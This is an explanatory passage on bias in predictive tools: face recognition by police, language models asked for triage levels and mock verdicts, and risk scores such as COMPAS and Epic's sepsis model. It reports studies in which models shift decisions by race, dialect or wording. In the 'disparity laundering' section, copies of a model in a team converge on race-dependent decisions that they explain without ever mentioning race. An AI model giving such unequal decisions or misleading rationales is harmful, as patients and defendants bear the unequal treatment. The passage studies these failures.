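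In Britain, the inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a search result is intelligence rather than evidence. Some made too few further enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Operators had also uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. Forces made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, so officers had to review more than 200,000 sets of results. The inspectors did not conclude that such failures were typical, but the failures show that officers do not always follow written safeguards.

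The inspectors also found custody images that forces should have deleted. Deleting them would protect the people in them from false matches whatever the threshold. For everyone else in the database, the best protection after a wrong match is evidence unrelated to their face, such as phone records or the number-plate search in the Florida case, if police look for it before making an arrest.

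## Language models that assess patients and defendants: decisions that change with wording

Hospitals and courts do much of their work with text, such as a nurse's notes, a patient's message or a defendant's statement. A general language model can read these and return a triage level or a verdict without being trained for either task. But its decision can change with the patient's race, the tone of the message or the speaker's dialect, even when the relevant facts stay the same.

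### How a language model becomes a classifier

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. A user can turn it into a classifier by writing a prompt that describes the case and restricts the possible answers. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) told models to act as an emergency physician, described a patient and asked for a triage level from 1 (resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). A researcher can get a verdict by comparing the probabilities of "convicted" and "acquitted" as the next word.

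The model computes a score z for each token, and the probability of answer k is

P(k) = e^(z_k/T) / sum of e^(z_j/T) over all tokens

T is the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Wang and colleagues set it to 0.7. Suppose only levels 2 and 3 are plausible for a patient, with scores of 2.0 and 2.4. The model answers "2" with a probability of 36%. If one extra word in the prompt raises the score for level 2 by 0.5, the probability becomes 54%. If level 2 had started three points behind level 3, the same word would have raised its probability only from 1.4% to 2.7%. Small changes in wording therefore affect the answer most in borderline cases.

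The X-ray networks learned from labelled X-rays, so their developers could set some aside for testing. A general language model learns from an enormous collection of text, and it is often unclear which patients or defendants are in-distribution for it.

### Changing one detail at a time

A paired test avoids this problem. Researchers write two versions of a case that differ in one detail, give both to the model and compare its decisions. Wang and colleagues changed "A 47-year-old male" to "A 47-year-old Black male" and changed nothing else. The method comes from research on human discrimination. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan used it to test whether employers preferred applicants named Emily and Greg to those named Lakisha and Jamal.

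When a model does worse at a new hospital, the patients, the equipment and the labels may all have changed. A paired test changes only one detail, so that detail must be responsible for any difference beyond random variation. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it therefore cannot show which of two decisions is right, and a model that put every patient at level 3 would pass.

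Language models can seem reliable in tests of robustness yet show bias in other tests. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found that language models coped better than conventional machine learning with distribution shifts and missing data in emergency triage, but also showed biases by sex and race.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so researchers need to separate random variation from the effects of wording. They can measure how often answers to an identical prompt change and subtract that rate, or check whether the changes mostly go in one direction, since random changes should go both ways about equally. Testing many details also produces some differences by chance. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) tested consumer complaints rewritten in 36 social styles. To guard against chance findings, the researchers fixed their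 analysis in advance and ran it only once on 1,000 new complaints.

### Labels added to emergency cases

Omar, Soffer and colleagues added labels such as "Black", "high-income" or "unhoused" to descriptions of emergency patients in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (2024). For each version, nine models decided whether the patient was urgent, which tests to run, where to provide treatment and whether to recommend a mental health assessment. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, the final study, which *Nature Medicine* published in April 2025, used 1,000 cases in 32 versions each and collected more than 1.7 million responses.

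The effect depended heavily on the question. These figures come from the 2024 preprint, which used 500 cases in 24 versions.

| Decision | Model | Label | Change in score from the unlabelled version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health assessment | GPT-4o | Unhoused | +73.3% |
| Mental health assessment | GPT-4o | Transgender man | +40.6% |
| Mental health assessment | Phi-3.5-mini | Arab | −8.2% |
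| Level of treatment | Phi-3.5-mini | Unhoused | +13.6% |
| Amount of testing | Qwen-2-72B | High income | +7.4% |
| Urgency | Llama-3.1-70B | Black | +2.7% |

Only two of the nine models showed any significant difference in urgency. The 23 labels, nine models and four questions gave 828 comparisons, of which about 41 would pass the usual significance test by chance. The result for Black patients (p = 0.035) is therefore weak evidence on its own, but chance cannot explain the large differences in mental health recommendations. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the main patterns in the published study remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

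In that study, models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times more often than was clinically indicated, according to *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* (Becker's Hospital Review). They also recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and no further tests more often for low-income patients.

### Typing errors and tone in patients' messages

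A model's advice may also depend on how patients write. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) made nine changes that should not affect the medical advice to 61 questions from cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit. They gave the messages to GPT-4, two Llama models and a medical model, and recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

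The table shows how often the advice on managing at home changed, in percentage points above the rate at which it changed when the researchers reran the original message. "Less care" means that the model told the patient to stay at home when it had not done so for the original message. The last column counts cases where clinicians' answers showed that this advice was wrong.

| Change to the message | Any change in advice | Change to less care | Wrong change to less care |
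|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic, "colourful" language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, presumably because the models made fewer errors of other kinds. A hospital that measured only accuracy would have missed the shift towards telling ill people to stay at home.

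A small language model, Llama-3-8B, rewrote the messages to change tone and gender, so it may have altered some medical details by accident. It also sorted the answers. But the advice also shifted for the messages with typing errors, added spaces and changed capital letters, which a simple program produced.

The changes tended to harm women more. With extra spaces, for instance, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. Removing every mention of gender did not make the advice equal, because the advice also differed between patients the models inferred to be male and female.

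In a separate test on 1,333 cases that included simulated conversations with patients, diagnostic accuracy fell by about seven points on average after such changes. Gourabathina and colleagues aimed to show that answers change, and they caution that a given change in wording will not reliably shift answers in one direction.

### Disparity Laundering: bias in teams of models

Some developers combine several copies of a model into a team, hoping that discussion will correct individual errors. Wang and colleagues tested whether discussion also corrects bias, using 120 real emergency cases and five models: Qwen3, Mistral, MedGemma, Phi-4 and Llama.

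1. Five copies of the same model each assess the patient independently.
2. In two rounds of discussion, each copy sees some of the others' decisions and can revise its own. Wang and colleagues tried four arrangements. Each copy saw all the others, its two neighbours in a ring or only the one before it in a chain, or else the copies communicated through a central one.
3. A final call to the model reads the five decisions and commits the team to one.

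They ran every combination of model and arrangement three times, for a total of 60 runs. In 57 runs, the team gave the Black versions more urgent triage on average than the White versions, and the other three runs showed no difference. The average gap for each combination was small, between 0.02 and 0.07 triage levels. A gap of 0.05 means that, on balance, one Black version in 20 was rated one level more urgent than the matching White version.

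The 60 runs reuse the same 120 cases, so they are not independent evidence. Still, the changes were lopsided. When copies of Llama answered on their own, they rated the Black version more urgent in 99 pairs and the White version more urgent in 11.

Comparing accuracy between the groups would not have revealed this. For the 60 cases with a reference triage level, no model's average error differed by more than 0.034 levels between the Black and White versions. Decisions can differ even when errors are equal. For example, if the right level is 3 and a model assigns 4 to the White version and 2 to the Black one, it is wrong by one level both times, but one patient waits much longer.

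Reading individual patients' records would not have revealed the disparity either. In one case, three of the five copies gave the Black version of the patient a more urgent level than the White version. The other two then changed their answers to match, so the final record showed unanimous agreement. When Wang and colleagues had two of the models write down their reasons, none of the 1,983 explanations for the differing decisions mentioned race. The researchers call this disparity laundering, because an unequal decision looks like a neutral consensus.

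A paired test of a single model would have revealed the racial gap, because the gap existed before any discussion. But the test might not have predicted the gap in a team, which was at least as large as before the discussion in 13 of the 20 combinations and smaller in seven. The data are too noisy to support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that different arrangements worsen the bias in different models. Mistral's gap ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four arrangements before the copies had communicated, when the arrangement could not have affected their answers. That range is wider than most of the changes that Wang and colleagues attribute to discussion.

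They also found a gap between the sexes that a test of the model alone or of the final decision would miss. In teams of Qwen3 with a central copy, recommendations for scans shifted in ten cases during the first round of discussion, always in favour of men. The final decisions showed no difference between the sexes. This analysis was exploratory and covered only the cases in which something had changed.

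### Why the direction matters

Many people would expect a model to give Black patients lower priority, not higher. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which Black men were 41% more likely than white women to receive too low a priority. A model that gives Black patients higher priority might therefore seem to correct a human bias.

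Wang and colleagues reject this argument. Moving one patient up the queue moves another down, and unnecessary tests and admissions carry risks. The shift would correct the human error only if it reached the patients whose urgency staff had underestimated, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it did. The shift slightly reduced the average error for the Black versions in four of the five models, but only because the models tended to underestimate urgency in general.

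The right correction also depends on the direction of the bias. A hospital that knew about the X-ray networks that missed illness in Black patients might lower the threshold for urgent care for them, which would widen the gap here. The hospital also cannot assume that one group always gets more care. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, Qwen recommended more transfers for uninsured patients but less pain medication for women. Omar and colleagues' overall bias score would hide such a contrast because it ignores whether a difference is positive or negative.

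### Dialect in hypothetical trials

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model treats people differently when only their dialect suggests their race. They adapted the matched-guise technique, in which linguists ask listeners to judge speakers of two dialects. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. For example, "I be so happy when I wake up" became "I am so happy when I wake up". They also used tweets from each dialect that did not match in meaning.

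They put each tweet into a prompt about a defendant and compared the probabilities of the possible outcomes. The tweet was the only evidence.

| Hypothetical trial | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted of an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Sentenced to death rather than life for murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |

The study covered 12 versions of five models, the newest being GPT-4. When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 openly about African Americans, the models' strongest associations were all positive, but the adjectives they linked to African American English were all negative. Tests with Appalachian English and garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing did not explain the results.

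More recent models still associate African American English with negative traits, as several generations of earlier models did. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), all 19 models tested, from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China, rated texts in the dialect as less professional and their writers as less educated. All 19 also rated the writers as less hireable, though the difference was statistically significant for only 14. Because these are ratings rather than verdicts, they do not show whether the same models would convict more speakers of the dialect.

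*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes two likely causes. The dialect makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training collections, partly because filters remove it disproportionately often. Reward models, which score answers during later training, also often give higher scores to other kinds of English.

### Classifiers trained on court decisions

Other legal models learn from a court's past decisions. In FairLex, Chalkidis and colleagues trained small language models on earlier cases from four court systems and tested them on later ones. They scored the models by macro-F1, which weights every outcome equally.

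| Court and task | Training years | Test years | Highest-scoring group | Lowest-scoring group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights: rights violated | 2001–16 | 2017–19 | Cases against Central and Eastern European states, 70.2 | Cases against other states, 48.7 |
| Swiss Federal Supreme Court: appeal succeeds or fails | 2000–14 | 2017–20 | Penal law, 83.4 | Public law, 56.9 |
| Chinese criminal courts: length of sentence | 2013–17 | 2018 | Beijing, 66.8 | Sichuan, 56.4 |
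| US Supreme Court: topic of the case | 1946–82 | 1991–2016 | Organisations as respondents, 81.1 | People as respondents, 74.9 |

Because the groups contain different cases, these gaps can't be interpreted like a difference in a paired test. Scores may be highest for Swiss penal law because its rulings are more uniform and so easier to predict. At the European court, the category on which the model did worst made up 7% of the test cases against Central and Eastern European states and 57% of those against the other states. The model could therefore score very differently on the two groups even if its error rate within each category were the same for both.

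Each model was trained and tested on the same court system, so the results do not show how well a model would work in another country. They also cannot show how much accuracy fell over time, because no model was tested on cases from its training years. Ovcharov's study of Ukrainian courts included such a test, so it could measure the steep fall in accuracy on wartime cases.

### Do these results apply to real systems?

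Asking a model to judge guilt from a tweet is an artificial test, since courts don't decide cases that way. With no real evidence, a model may rely on dialect far more than it would with a full case file. Medical tests are often artificial too. Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* that most evaluations of language models for triage use simulated scenarios or curated data. In an emergency department, a nurse or doctor would also see the patient, though the police cases show that human review does not reliably catch errors.

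One test of a product already in use gives this reply some support. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's consumer health tool 60 cases under 16 sets of conditions. They found no significant effect of race, gender or barriers to care, but Medical Brief reports that the confidence intervals were too wide to rule out clinically important differences.

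The product still recommended too little urgency in 52% of the emergencies. Its advice also depended strongly on wording. Playing down the symptoms multiplied the odds of a less urgent recommendation by 11.7, according to Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). That would raise a 10% chance of such a recommendation to about 57%.

Some differences in how models treat patients could also be medically justified. A doctor may ask about mental health more often when a patient is homeless, because mental illness is more common among homeless people. A paired test cannot distinguish sensible use of such information from a stereotype. This argument is less convincing for the largest effects that Omar and colleagues found, which neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported. It does not apply to extra spaces in a message, which are unrelated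 to how ill the patient is, or to a defendant's dialect, which is not evidence of guilt.

A better reason for doubt is that the results from Omar, Gourabathina and Hofmann all come from models that far more capable ones have since replaced. Even the 2026 team experiment used models small enough for the researchers to run on their own computers. The size of these effects in the best current models is therefore uncertain. But greater capability alone is unlikely to remove them, because Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models processed African American English better and were also more biased against its speakers.

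### Repairs

Researchers have tried to fix these problems with instructions, by hiding information and by changing the training.

| Repair | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts meant to reduce GPT-4o's bias | Omar and colleagues | Less bias in 67% of cases |
| Telling the final step of a team to ignore race | Wang and colleagues | Gap changed by about 0.02 levels at most, in no consistent direction |
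| Hiding race from the final step only | Wang and colleagues | Same |
| Warning every copy in the team about bias | Wang and colleagues | Gap grew in 17 of 20 combinations |
| Hiding race from the start | Wang and colleagues | No gap, with similar accuracy |
| Training on human feedback | Hofmann and colleagues | More positive statements about African Americans, but no significant change in dialect prejudice |

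The 67% figure comes from UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. Prompts may have worked better in that study because it used a different model and different questions. Fixes applied at the end of the team's discussion came too late, because the copies' triage levels already reflected the patient's race. Warning every copy may have backfired by drawing attention to race, but the experiment did not test this.

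Wang and colleagues prefer a more elaborate fix, in which each copy of a model receives a version of the patient with a different racial label, or with none, and the copies then compare decisions. When every copy received all the others' decisions, the gap between decisions for the Black and White versions shrank by 67 to 94% by the last round. In the chain, where the decisions were never pooled, the gap grew in three of the five models.

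Under this scheme, the team makes one final decision per patient, and the final step reads the unlabelled text, so the decision cannot depend on the patient's recorded race. Deleting the label at the start achieves the same thing with far less computing. The scheme might be worth the extra computing where other details still reveal race, but Wang and colleagues did not test it on such cases. Direct comparison can also do harm. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) finds that models show more bias when they rate two dialects together than separately.

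Chalkidis and colleagues applied the methods that had helped with Waterbirds and X-rays to the classifiers trained on court decisions, but none worked consistently across the courts. Group distributionally robust optimisation raised the lowest score among the three Swiss languages from 65.0 to 69.9, but lowered the lowest score among areas of law from 56.9 to 52.6. On the American cases, using adversarial removal to hide whether a decision was liberal or conservative lowered the average score from 78.1 to 41.0.

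Dialect is harder to hide than a racial label because it appears throughout a statement. A court could translate a defendant's words into standard English before giving them to a model, but a translation error could change the meaning of the evidence. Speakers of African American English already face this risk because their words are sometimes transcribed incorrectly in criminal cases.

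## Risk scores in courts and hospitals: the same failures without deep networks

Courts and hospitals relied on numerical risk scores long before language models could read a case file. Many of these scores come from logistic regression, which adds up a few weighted features and has no hidden layers. If a formula with six inputs also fails when the population changes, depth cannot fully explain why deep networks fail on unfamiliar data.

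### Arrest predictions for a later generation

In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model that predicts arrests in one generation works for the next. They used data on 1,057 people from a representative sample of Chicago neighbourhoods. The older cohort was born between 1979 and 1988, and the younger cohort in the mid-1990s.

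Montana and colleagues' simplest model was a logistic regression on six features: sex, race, self-control in adolescence, family poverty, and the caregiver's marital status and immigrant generation. It adds a constant, called the intercept, to the weighted features and converts the total into the probability of an arrest between the ages of 17 and 24. A second model used 35 features and a lasso penalty, which shrinks the weights to limit overfitting. They trained both models on the older cohort and then applied them to each cohort.

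| | Six features | 35 features |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, older cohort | 0.726 | 0.730 |
| AUROC, younger cohort | 0.669 | 0.712 |
| Calibration slope, older cohort | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Calibration slope, younger cohort | 0.53 | 0.64 |

A slope of 0.53 means that among younger people to whom the model gave a 40% risk, police arrested only about 21%. The predictions were 1/0.53 = 1.89 times the actual rate, or 89% too high. The larger model's predictions were 56% too high. Random forests, which average many decision trees and can fit far more complicated patterns, gave similar results.

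The six-feature model over-predicted arrests by about 67% for Black people, 104% for Latinos, and 122% for a group of white people and others, mostly Asian. It had been well calibrated for all three groups in the older cohort. Montana and colleagues conclude that cohort bias is distinct from racial bias. But these are relative errors, and a group with higher predicted risks can have a smaller relative error but a larger error in percentage points.

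The cause was a fall in arrests. In Chicago, the major types of arrest fell by at least two-thirds between the 1990s and recent years. A model's intercept is the score it gives someone whose features add nothing. The intercept was −0.770 in the model for the older cohort, which gives a risk of 32%, and −1.696 in a model that the researchers trained on the younger cohort, which gives 16%. The model for the older cohort thus predicted twice the risk for such a person.

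Lowering the intercept would not fully fix the model, because some of the weights changed too. The weight on having a single caregiver rose from 0.16 to 0.68, and the weight on having a first-generation immigrant caregiver went from −0.50 to +0.45. This is concept shift, because the same features now correspond to a different risk. According to Montana and colleagues, earlier work on the same data attributed the difference in arrests about equally to changes in criminal behaviour and changes in policing.

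The ranking of people also changed. On average, models trained on the younger cohort put only 53% of the younger people whom the old models had placed in the riskiest quarter in that quarter too. Different methods trained on the same cohort agreed much more, with overlaps of 65 to 98%. But those methods all learned from the same training examples, so some of the disagreement between cohorts may come from fitting small samples.

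The participants were ordinary residents, whereas courts score defendants, for whom past arrests are usually the main predictor. Adding arrests at ages 17 and 18 to the model reduced the over-prediction of later arrests, but only to 67% with the classic features and 35% with the full set. Montana and colleagues recommend frequent updates. New York City used a pretrial tool from 2003 until 2020 without updating it. Even an updated tool can become outdated, since many of the downward trends in arrests have since levelled off or reversed.

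### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Its owner, equivant (formerly Northpointe), keeps the exact formula secret. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. In the table, a medium or high score counts as a prediction of reoffending.

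| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, according to the records | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of positive predictions that were right | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called the program biased because of the two error rates. Northpointe replied that a positive prediction was about equally reliable for both groups. Both are correct about the figures. The two measures of fairness conflict because the groups had different reoffending rates, as happens with X-rays when groups have different disease rates.

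The records may be biased. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) point out that the link between arrests and offending can vary with a person's characteristics. If police catch a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, some white defendants recorded as not reoffending did reoffend, and every row of the table is wrong as a measure of crime.

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a linear model with two features predicted reoffending nearly as well as COMPAS, which they said used 137. The two features were age and total number of previous convictions, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that most of the 137 items measure a defendant's needs and are not used in the risk score. This corrects the description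 of COMPAS but does not affect the accuracy comparison. Similarly, in the Chicago results, going from six features to 35 barely raised the AUROC in the older cohort. Since more features helped so little, a deep network would probably not have done much better.

### Are people better or more consistent?

Dressel and Farid also found that people with little or no legal expertise predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment with 645 online participants and got nearly the same result. People who learned after each answer whether it was right were 64% accurate, and COMPAS was 65% accurate. But the formulas did better than people in three other sets of cases.

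In one of these, the task was to predict violent reoffending, which only 11% of defendants went on to commit. COMPAS was 89% accurate, compared with 83% for people who received feedback and 60% for people who did not, even though the researchers had told them the overall rate. Predicting that nobody will reoffend is also 89% accurate, so comparing rankings is more informative. In a set where 9% of people returned to prison, participants who had detailed case descriptions and no feedback placed 58% of those who returned in the half they rated riskiest. The figure was 74% for an existing checklist and 80% for a logistic regression.

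In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied real bail decisions by New York City judges. The judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants a machine-learning model rated riskiest, while jailing others it rated much safer. More than half of the high-risk defendants they released then missed a court date, so the judges do not seem to have had reassuring information that the model lacked.

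A formula at least gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, but this also means an outdated one makes the same kind of error for a whole generation. Montana and colleagues suggest that judges may do this too if they learned to recognize risky defendants when crime was higher, though none of these studies measured this.

### Epic's sepsis score

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, released a score meant to warn doctors of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The score was a penalised logistic regression. Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

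In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. Epic's fact sheet gives 0.76 to 0.83, as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The model triggered alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. About 12% of the alerts were for patients who had sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics in all but 183 of the 843 cases it caught.

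Part of the difference comes from the labels. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which one of the researchers called imprecise in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, though he added that Epic's own analysis was not wrong. Another likely cause is that the score used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the score could rise because of that suspicion, much as a collapsed-lung detector can respond to the drain that doctors insert. The Michigan researchers excluded scores from after a doctor had intervened.

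The score's performance also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites external AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, which found that the score did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. Very ill patients may show many of the signs of sepsis without having it.

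Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before. Hospitals can adjust the model using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment.

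| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new, more complicated version beat the old one at every site, where the old AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The study does not show how much of the improvement came from the trees and how much from the local adjustment. Thresholds still do not transfer between sites, and Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour and had no completed blood count, because Epic advises against using the early scores without one. A hospital would have no reliable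 warning for these patients.

The new score is also better at identifying cases before doctors do. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before a doctor first ordered antibiotics or certain infection tests, the AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. In the cases the score caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site. They did not test whether using the score saves lives. An audit found no clear sign that the score worked worse for any age, sex, racial or ethnic group. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

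### When treatment hides the risk

Treatment can also make high-risk patients look low-risk in the data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes several models that researchers trained in the 1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. One model, made of readable rules, learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the model's prediction to send them home would have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk.

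A useful model can create the same problem for its successor. Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients with a certain pattern of test results would die without extra care. A model flags all 100, doctors give them extra care, and only 20 die. A new model trained on these records will estimate the risk at 20%. The estimate would be even lower if the first model had saved more lives. If doctors then stop giving the extra care because the risk looks low, deaths could rise back to 40.

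Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated this process with about 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston, varying how often doctors acted on a model's warnings and how well the treatment worked. After one round of retraining, a model that predicted deaths lost 9 to 39% of its specificity at 90% sensitivity. A mortality model also lost 8 to 15% of its specificity if it was built after the hospital had started using a model for kidney injury, because use of the first model had changed the data. The usual remedy for an outdated score is to retrain it on recent data, so hospitals need to record which patients received different care because of an alert.

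Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues defined sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to order both. A false alarm could then count as a correct prediction. The rate of sepsis did not change after the new score came into use, which suggests this effect was small.

### Simple and deep models on artificial patients

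In 2025, Pias, Afrose and colleagues compared simple and deep models that predict deaths in intensive care (*Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*). They took records of real survivors with healthy vital signs, changed the values to dangerous ones, such as very slow breathing, and checked whether each model's predicted risk of death rose above its alarm threshold. On average, the models recognised only 34% of the dangerous cases.

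Two of the models were LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, one of which first processed each vital sign separately. The third was a logistic regression on summary figures such as a patient's average and highest temperature.

| Artificial cases recognised | Logistic regression | LSTM | LSTM with separate vital signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One abnormal vital sign | 38% | 38% | 22% |
| Several abnormal vital signs | 6% | 46% | 69% |
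| Vital signs that worsen over time | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

The logistic regression did badly partly because each feature can push its score in only one direction. Very low and very high blood pressure are both dangerous, but a weight that raises the risk for one lowers it for the other. Yet it did best when the researchers varied patients' level of consciousness, and its estimates rose fairly steadily with the severity of the injury. The LSTM with separate vital signs estimated almost no risk of death for some severely injured patients and a 58% risk for a moderately injured one. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, responded better than the ordinary LSTM to several vital signs but still missed very slow breathing and high fever.

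The 34% figure comes from artificial cases, so it does not show that these models would miss two-thirds of dying patients in a real hospital. Pias and colleagues used published normal ranges to label nearly all the cases, and doctors reviewed only 18. Many real patients with one abnormal vital sign survive, and few have one extreme value with everything else normal. The artificial cases were also much further from the training data than an ordinary test set. But a model that does not respond to very slow breathing has a serious flaw that the ordinary test set had not revealed. Giving the rarer outcome more weight in training, or adding artificial examples of it, did little to help.

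### Are readable models safer?

The asthma case is the best-known argument for simple models. The most accurate model in that project was a neural network, with an AUROC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers could have corrected for asthma, but they decided not to use the network on patients because it might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see.

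Caruana and colleagues later built a readable model that was about as accurate on pneumonia data as the best of the complex methods they tried. It adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus some terms for pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect the curve for age or blood pressure and correct it. A curve can also assign high risk to both very low and very high values, which a single weight can't do.

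A readable model helps only if its owner publishes it and the reader knows enough to spot the mistake. COMPAS and Epic's first score were not deep networks, but outsiders could not inspect the full formulas, so they had to compare the predictions with what happened to people. Even a published formula would not have revealed the error in the Chicago predictions, because its weights were reasonable for the people whose data produced them and could not have shown that arrests would fall. New data and monitoring protect against that kind of failure.

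Simple models often don't work well for images and text. A logistic regression could give each pixel of an X-ray its own weight, but the same pixel can show a rib in one patient and lung in another, so the model would be inaccurate and its weights meaningless. A partial solution is to have a network measure something doctors understand, such as the width of the heart, and pass the result to a readable formula. Doctors could then check the formula and compare the measurement with the image, but the network could still mismeasure images from a new scanner.
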